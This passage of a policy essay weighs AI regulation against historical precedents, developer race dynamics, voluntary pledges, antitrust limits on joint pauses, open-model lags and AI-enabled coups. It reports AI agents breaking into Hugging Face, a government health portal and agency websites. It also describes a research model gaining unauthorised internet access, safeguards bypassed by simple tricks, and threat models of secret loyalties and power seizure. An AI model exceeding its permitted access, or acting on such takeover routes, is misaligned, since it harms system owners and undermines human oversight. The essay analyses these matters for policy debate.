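| Steamboat boilers | About 31 years | Equipment and operation | None known; Treasury favored one device | Engineers' resistance |
| Radio | About 7 years of broadcasting under a weak 1912 law | Use of frequencies and, in practice, content | Repeated, by both parties | Congress, courts, leaks and newspapers, often late |
| Atomic energy | Almost none | Knowledge, materials, production and use | Oppenheimer; arguably The Progressive | Another publisher in 1979; nothing in time for Oppenheimer |
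| Recombinant DNA | About 4 years | Experiments, mainly with federal money | None known | Not needed |
| Encryption | None for exports; home use stayed free | Export, including online publication | Pressure to preserve surveillance | Lawsuits, industry and public opposition |

Every technology in the table eventually came under some special federal rule. This is weak evidence that regulation always comes, because people remember these cases partly for the fights over regulating them. The internet is a counterexample. Samples and Matzko write that regulating it directly was politically untouchable for two decades after the courts struck down the Communications Decency Act in 1997. The form of regulation also varied widely. For recombinant DNA it was a condition on research grants, and for encryption the rules never covered domestic use. Patel can therefore accept that some rule is coming and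 still deny that it has to create a licensing agency.

Encryption is the best case for regulating only harmful uses. Officials warned that criminals and terrorists would exploit it, and some did, but banks and online shops also came to depend on it. Steamboats are the best case against that approach, since a manslaughter law did little to stop boiler explosions, while pressure tests apparently prevented many of them. Nuclear materials also support control before use, because punishing someone for using a bomb would come too late to prevent the harm.

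Political abuse was worst in radio, which combined a vague standard, frequent license renewals and a politically valuable product. Five cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered. The NIH also had wide discretion, but a president had little to gain from controlling a laboratory's choice of bacteria, whereas favorable news coverage could help him win an election. Discretion is probably most dangerous when officials want something from the company they regulate. AI developers have much that officials want, including surveillance tools and influence over what millions of people read.

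### Where the comparison with AI is weak

An inspector can check a boiler's main danger, explosion, by measuring the pressure it withstands. No single number captures all the dangers of a general-purpose model, which can write a school essay, find a software flaw or help design a pathogen. A test for one danger, such as help with biological weapons, could still be closer to the 1852 limits on boiler pressure than to radio's "public interest" standard. But a new model may have abilities that last year's test does not measure, a problem boiler inspectors didn't face because the physics of steam stayed the same.

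Speed also matters because AI changes faster than steamboats did. Congress took 14 years to replace the failed steamboat law of 1838, but boats still worked much the same way in 1852. A similar delay in AI could outlast several generations of models. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, there may also be no chance to learn from the first disaster, the way Congress learned from the Moselle explosion.

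The U.S. government also starts with less control over AI than it had over atomic energy or genetics research. It could monopolize atomic energy because it had built the industry, and it could steer geneticists because it paid for their research. But industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law. To control AI, the government would have to take control from companies that already have the technology, or bargain with them.

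Speech is the hardest part of the comparison. Radio stations broadcast what their owners or guests said, and Morland and Bernstein wanted to publish their own work. An AI model writes a new answer for each user, which may be political opinion, medical advice or step-by-step help with a weapon. Some models can also carry out the steps. A rule written for machines could therefore cover a lot of ordinary speech, but protecting everything a model writes could protect instructions that no publisher has ever printed.

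## Whether developers can coordinate without government

Biologists postponed their riskiest recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 without waiting for a law. If AI developers could restrain themselves in the same way, Patel's problem would mostly disappear, because officials would not need new powers. But AI companies are competing to sell a product, and the biologists were not. Whether the companies can all hold back depends on how much each would gain by going ahead while the others waited.

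### Two versions of the race

Suppose that two companies each choose between working carefully and working fast. The table shows what each would gain under two sets of assumptions.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 4 each |
| One fast, one careful | 4 for the fast company, 0 for the careful one | 3 for the fast company, 0 for the careful one |
| Both fast | 1 each | 1 each |

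In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by going fast, whatever the other does. It earns 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a fast one. Both companies therefore go fast and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had been careful. Promising to be careful doesn't help, because each company still gains by breaking its promise.

A penalty can make being careful the better choice. A fast company that expects to lose *p* earns 4 − *p* against a careful rival and 1 − *p* against a fast one. A careful company earns 3 and 0 in the same two cases, so being careful is better once *p* exceeds 1. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 4.

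The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A company that goes fast alone now earns 3, less than the 4 it would get from shared caution, perhaps because an accident would ruin both companies. A company that trusts its rival to be careful has no reason to cheat, but one that expects its rival to go fast should still go fast too. If the rival is careful with probability *q*, being careful earns 4*q* on average and going fast earns 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so being careful is better when *q* is above one half. Reliable information about the rival may then be enough to keep both companies careful, without any penalty.

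The case for government is much stronger if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma than if they are in a stag hunt. They may be in both games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests that puts AI models into such games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This seems about right, because a company loses little by sharing a method for catching deceptive models but could lose its market by delaying its best product.

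Executives tend to say they would slow down if others did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who replied "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers don't show which game the companies are in, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a joint pause to a joint race, though it would be tempted to cheat once the pause began.

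### What formal models predict

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an influential early model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they circulated in 2013 and published in 2016. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its ability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Teams choose only once, so none can react to another's choice.

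"Racing to the Precipice" found that danger generally rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. More surprisingly, it also rises when teams know more about each other's abilities. The reason is easiest to see in the simplest case, where abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and each team regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

- If nobody knows anyone's ability, each team chooses a safety level of 1 divided by the number of teams. The risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.
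- If everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead over the next team, which will drop all its precautions to win. The average lead is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five, so the average risk rises to 67 and 83 percent.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) uses a model in which fear of coming second causes the trouble. If *V* is the value of the market, *S* the share left for the second company, π the chance that the technology is safe, *D* the damage a disaster does to each company and *I* the leader's investment, the companies can expect:

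- First company: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Second company: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A company faces the same expected loss from disaster whether it goes first or second, so that loss doesn't affect which it prefers. Going first is better once the market's value *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large the damage *D*. With an investment *I* of 10, damage of 100, a 20 percent share *S* for the second company and an 80 percent chance π of safety, companies rush to deploy once the market is worth about 21, although even the winner expects a loss until it is worth about 47. At 21, both expect to lose about 17. They would lose nothing if they trusted each other to wait, so this race resembles the stag hunt. The paper nonetheless treats direct deals between AI companies as unprofitable under current conditions and rare in practice.

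*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a similar model with two identical players, roughly the United States and China. The real race may have more players, and an agreement is harder to reach when more parties have to trust one another.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can watch each other and change how fast they develop AI at any time. Each company profits from its own progress and loses from its rival's. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

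Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of full-speed progress adds about 20 percent to a company's own profits and takes about 10 percent from its rival's. Safety research moves at half of full speed, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each one's profits grow about 5 percentage points a year faster. Both therefore prefer to race when the risk of disaster is below 5 percent a year. Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and pacing can each be stable, much as in the stag hunt. Above 10 percent, constant racing is no longer stable, because even a company with a narrow lead over a rival that never slows would gain by holding back for a while.

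The low-risk case is troubling for anyone who hopes to do without government. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Ten percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year. With the invented numbers, companies that cared only about profit would race at that risk even if they trusted each other completely, because the only harm from a disaster in the model is lost profit. Real executives also want to stay alive, which should make them more cautious. But an agreement among companies will reflect what the companies want, and the public may want a much slower pace.

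Secrecy makes cooperation harder in this model. A company that hides its progress until release can build up a lead before its rival reacts, so in the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if that delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let an outside evaluator work inside them and report on unreleased models. Pacing also fails if safety research starts too far behind. The leader then keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up.

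*Racing to Ruin* adds the problem of trust. In its model, each company can stop for good but isn't sure that its rival ever would. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes, but with a lot of trust, two rational companies will very probably stop. When trust is middling, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each company waits to see the other stop. But openness helps more in this model than in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's, because companies can respond to what they learn. Real companies can too, so the newer models are probably the better guide to the effects of openness.

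### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

By December 2025, the evaluation group METR had counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, missed its own deadline for the final version and published it in August 2025. That month, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

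Publishing a framework is easy and matters less than the promise to stop. The companies set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have crossed them. Some also made exceptions in case a competitor took fewer precautions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 policy said it might lower its safeguards in a similar situation, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

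These clauses are reasonable in principle. Players in a stag hunt also cooperate on the condition that others do, and the threat of a renewed race can deter cheating. But a company has to judge its rivals mostly from the outside, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that they are careless. If every company has such a clause, one reckless developer can lead all the others to lower their standards.

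Anthropic weakened its promise further in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously committed to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In return, it promises regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap.

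Anthropic said it made the change because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had not acted, and no single company could meet some of the stricter requirements. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. A company that stops alone is in effect the careful company that gets 0 in the payoff table. Anthropic had made safety central to its identity and still gave up this promise, which is strong evidence against relying on unilateral promises.

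In June, Anthropic instead proposed a joint approach, saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The day before, OpenAI had argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). They say that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). They asked Washington to back an international framework, so many of the people best placed to coordinate privately don't expect that to be enough.

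### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. On August 18, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. On September 28, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

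Developers can therefore sometimes pause despite competition. But these pauses were short, and OpenAI used them to repair faults in its own systems, which it had good commercial reasons to do. It also decided for itself when to resume. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, about two weeks after OpenAI announced the August pause, so that pause probably did little to set OpenAI back against its competitors. These examples don't show that a developer would stop for a year while safety research caught up.

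OpenAI's handling of incidents is a bigger problem for coordination. It learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but told the Australian government only on September 10, through a public mailbox. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, adds that OpenAI then left the case off a list of incidents it published. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that OpenAI agents had also accessed websites of two US government agencies, which OpenAI had not noticed. Rivals deciding whether to trust OpenAI therefore can't rely on its own reports, because even honest reports can miss incidents.

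### The White House pledge

AI executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on September 29, and President Trump signed it too. The companies said they would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and give staff the authority to keep models from breaking into computer systems. They also said they would hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee to review the results. Some of the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

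Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for breaking the accord but did not say what they would be. According to Görgen, no public authority receives the auditors' reports.

The pledge does little to change either game. It sets no penalty that would make cheating unprofitable in a prisoner's dilemma. It gives rivals little of the information they would need in a stag hunt, because each auditor reports to the board of the company that hired it. It also sets no common threshold at which the companies would slow down. Its best feature may be that it allows for later legislation, with the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

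OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a private body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to launch by early 2027. Its work would include defining how companies report incidents. Shared reporting rules would address the information problem, but companies with a record of late disclosure would write them.

### Antitrust law

American companies that agree to slow down AI development may break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, are typically illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that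 a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

A court might not accept safety as a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might treat an AI pause more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company that lost would owe triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials approved the pause.

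The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once they meet defined safety thresholds. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, but much more if the companies sign a formal contract. An intermediate version has each company sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

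Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma could in principle solve their problem with a contract that sets a large enough penalty for defecting. But the verification and penalty terms that would make the contract work would also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that the companies had restrained trade.

Developers that coordinate a slowdown risk being sued. In September 2026, soon after several AI executives had publicly supported slowing down, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to do so. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that the alleged coordination may have harmed paying subscribers. Company lawyers also worry about cooperation well short of a pause. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite these worries as a central reason for not working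 together more on security.

Some of this caution may be excessive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways to cooperate without a joint pause, including sharing incident reports and testing one another's models. Anthropic and OpenAI had already tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This answers the concern well for information sharing, which a stag hunt needs, but less well for an enforceable pause.

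### Proposed exemptions

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced an exemption on July 23, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. The risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that make such harms likely. A House version introduced the same day had nine co-sponsors from both parties, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Representative Bob Latta of Ohio offered similar language as an amendment to another House bill.

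Under the Senate bill, companies must tell the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, before a joint delay begins, which risk they are addressing and what they plan to restrict, but they don't need permission. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, though an insubstantial part of the agreement may serve another purpose. The attorney general can ask a court to stop an agreement that is likely to increase the overall risk.

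This design gives officials less power than a licensing system would, because they must persuade a court before blocking an agreement. But the government must keep the companies' notices secret, so customers and smaller competitors might not learn that the largest developers had agreed to hold back a technology. The bill's express warning against price-fixing, market division and boycotts applies to the clause on sharing information but does not mention the clause on delays. Under that clause, companies would have to rely on courts to read "exclusive purpose" strictly. The exemption would also permit agreements without requiring any company to join or anyone to check that members complied.

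AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to gain protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026), who are much more critical of large companies, also call the request a ruse.

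A company that wants both regulation and an exemption may be sincere, since it might want legal protection for a pause until Congress acts. The suspicion is still reasonable, because three leading companies that agreed to delay their next models could keep selling their current ones with less fear that a rival would make them obsolete. An agreement that also restricted smaller developers would protect the leaders' position even more.

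In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, including prompt answers to companies that ask about a specific plan. One noted that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Agencies can correct guidance more easily than a statute, but guidance also depends more on the officials in office, who could answer a favored company quickly and leave a critic waiting.

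Felstead thinks Congress could solve the problem most cleanly by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, since companies that obey a legal command are not conspiring. But this would replace private coordination with regulation. Even the lighter options require Congress to pass an exemption or federal agencies to say what they will tolerate, so American developers can hardly arrange a secure, enforceable pause without some help from government.

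### Developers in other countries

An agreement among American companies would leave out their foreign competitors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited this in rejecting any pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said in September, according to Axios.

Bessent's argument is strong against a long pause but weaker against a short one. Suppose the American companies are six months ahead and agree to work at half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts a year. The Americans could use that year for safety research but would finish it with no lead. A leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* may also pause while its rival catches up, but only because it expects the rival to slow down afterward.

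Private agreements between AI developers are hard to enforce across borders. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the voluntary Seoul commitments, but none was among the 12 companies with published frameworks that METR counted in December 2025. If a Chinese company broke a stronger agreement, an American partner could win damages in an American court but might still have trouble collecting them in China. An American antitrust exemption would not bind competition authorities in Europe or China. The same difficulties apply to the limits on AI capability that OpenAI's leaders proposed to other developers in November 2026.

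Anthropic's conditions for a pause are far from being met. It wants well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others have stopped. An auditor working for OpenAI and Anthropic could not inspect a data center in Hangzhou without the Chinese government's permission, and the US government would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese auditor in Texas. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted to do much with China: "Why would I want to do anything?"

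## How many developers will hold the most capable systems

Every additional competitor makes a joint slowdown harder to arrange, yet Patel is counting on there being many. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says he disagrees with people who think AI is too powerful to leave in private hands mainly because he expects it to be "very multipolar", with lots of competitive companies at each layer of the supply chain. He concedes that a single private company with an insurmountable lead would be unacceptable.

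Patel also predicts that almost anyone will be able to match today's leading models within twelve months. He could be right about this even if the rest of his forecast is wrong. If every other company trails the leader by a year, capabilities spread quickly, but one company still holds the most capable systems. How much that matters depends on what the company could do with a year's lead.

### How quickly capabilities spread

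The best evidence of fast spread comes from open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

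Other testers mostly find longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some of them secret, and published one set in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

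| Tester | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Some of the difference comes from method. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer clearly better. If the open model must score higher, the average lag rises to six months. Public benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 90. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they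 scored 42 and 80. The private test may be harder, but *How far behind are open models?* reports the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's average grew from three months to four, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla promotes open software, and it also says that the gap "resets every release cycle", so projecting these rates that far ahead is risky.

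Still, every lag in the table is under a year, and dangerous abilities have spread too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, can build complete cyberattacks on its own, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but independent results are consistent with theirs. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open model whose weights came out in November matched a closed model from June on three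 simulated networks.

The price of a given ability is also falling. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and estimates $6.12 for GLM-5.2, released in June. That is a drop of about 60 percent in four months. If prices kept falling at that rate, they would drop about 93 percent a year, slightly more than the 90 percent Patel assumed when he estimated the cost of mass surveillance. These are list prices, though, and a company trying to win customers may sell below cost.

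Augusto Marietti, who runs the American software company Kong, told Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that use of open-weight models had surged in a single quarter because the flagship models were "too expensive". The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that use of Chinese models tripled over a period in which use of American ones rose by two-thirds. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think the current interest differs from the excitement over DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, because they say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

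### Who is at the front

Far fewer developers are at the frontier. In a comparison that begins in 2023, Epoch AI found that every frontier model came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and always by at least four. On September 1, 2026, the four highest-scoring models in the ranking Mozilla uses were closed and the next four were open.

Developing the most capable systems costs far more than following the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. The leaders can also use revenue from sales to train their next models. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel put the cost of computing power at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt.

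Yet Zhipu, whose 2025 revenue was $105 million according to CAISI, stayed within about six months of the leaders. Followers save money because they know which methods worked. American companies also accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If that accusation is right, some followers depend on the leaders continuing to sell access to their best models.

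Patel's forecast is already wrong for chipmaking, because TSMC and its supplier ASML have so little competition. Amodei attributes much of America's lead to its export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and he wants democracies to share these goods with each other and deny them to adversaries. The number of frontier developers therefore depends on the decisions of a few governments as well as on competition.

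### Models that outsiders cannot use

The published lags all compare open models with publicly available closed models, but the leading developers have better models that they haven't released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources who describe internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than anything on sale. The sources are anonymous, but there is some public evidence. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Employees at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

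Suppose the best open model is three months behind the best public model, which is six months behind the best internal one. The open model's real lag is then nine months. At Mozilla's rate for closed models, the length of task a model can complete grows by a factor of about 1.5 in three months and about 3 in nine. If the leaders stopped releasing models altogether, the published lag between open and public models would shrink to nothing, while the real lag behind internal models would grow.

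Mills's report is evidence that few companies have the most capable systems, but not that only one does, because both Anthropic and OpenAI have such models. It also complicates the case for pre-release approval, because a company that expects officials to block a model can withhold it and keep using it itself. That reduces the public's risk from misuse by customers but gives the company an ability nobody else has.

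### How a small lead could grow

AI that speeds up AI research could widen a lead, because the leading company has the best model to use in its research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company is six months of ordinary progress ahead of another. The leader's model doubles the speed of its research, while the follower's weaker model makes its research only 1.5 times as fast. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of ordinary progress and the follower 18, so the gap has grown from 6 months to 12. If each new model speeds up research further, the gap grows faster still.

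If AI progress sped up, a developer that stayed the same number of months behind would fall further behind in capability. Amodei compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. At the pace of recent years, a six-month lead gives a far smaller advantage. If automated research made progress six times as fast, six months would bring as much progress as three years at the recent pace.

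Several things could slow this down. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Returns may also diminish as the easier discoveries run out. Much depends on whether the leader sells access to its best model, because a follower that can rent it gets much of the same help with research. A company that automates its research and keeps the resulting models to itself is the most likely to pull away from its competitors, and this case is the hardest to reconcile with Patel's forecast.

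### Private seizure of power

A large lead would be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its owner wanted. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) share Amodei's worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order. Their summary of the report, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, even in established democracies.

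They describe three ways in which AI would make a coup easier:

- Institutions could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to the person in charge.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems during development, and armies and agencies might then adopt those systems without knowing it.
- A few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

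Wiblin (2025) discusses with Davidson what a coup might look like in *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*. A group could subvert an existing army that relies on AI, or a private company could build its own armed forces. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the checks on their office.

Competition protects against only some of these risks. Exclusive access to the most capable AI requires a lead over other developers, so rivals with comparable models help prevent it. But an elected leader who wants an obedient AI workforce doesn't need a lead and could buy that workforce from any willing supplier. Having many companies also does little to prevent power from concentrating within one of them, where a few executives might control a model that most of their employees cannot use.

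Building a private army is probably the hardest route to power for a company. Factories and weapons take time to build and are difficult to hide, and the state already has an army. A lead of a few months in ordinary software seems far too short to overcome these obstacles. It is harder to be confident that a company would fail if it had a secret lead and automated research, or if its models already ran the army's systems.

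Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier models with several outside parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Sharing frontier models conflicts with the proposal to keep dangerous models inside the company, which leaves those models under the control of a few people. A compromise would be to give access to a limited group of outsiders, including some who answer to neither the company nor the president. Closer government oversight is also risky because it gives more influence over AI companies to heads of state, who are also among the likely plotters.

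### What many or few developers would mean

If many companies compete to build the most capable systems, the case for public control of any one of them is weak, because the government can buy from another when one refuses its terms. Patel says the Pentagon could have done this in its dispute with Anthropic. But competition also makes it easier for a government to find a company that will help with surveillance. Patel argues that spreading the technology more widely would make getting that help even easier, because the government could turn to open models. This is a reply to people who blame the dispute on there being only three leading companies, which makes them an easy target.

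A crowded field also makes it harder to coordinate on safety, for the reasons set out in the race models. The White House's voluntary review of models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

If only a few developers held the most capable systems, the government could gather them in one room and check what they had agreed, but it could also threaten them one at a time. Such pressure may not keep the number of developers small. The Economist reports that the US government's unpredictable decisions on access to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol have pushed customers toward Chinese open models, over which American officials have much less influence.

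So far, a few American companies hold the strongest systems and many others follow within a year, which fits neither outcome neatly. In that situation, Patel is right that corporate refusals will not stop mass surveillance, because it needs only last year's models. His forecast is weaker support for leaving the newest models without oversight, because the risks of exclusive access and a widening lead arise before others catch up.

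### What would settle the forecast

Better measurements could narrow the disagreement, and the most useful would cover models that the public never sees:

- Outside evaluators could test each leading company's best internal model on secret questions and record the date. Patel's claim about spread would hold up if other developers reached those scores within a year.
- The same tests would show how many independently owned companies are within, say, six months of the leader. Six would support his forecast, while one or two would undermine it even if open models kept improving.
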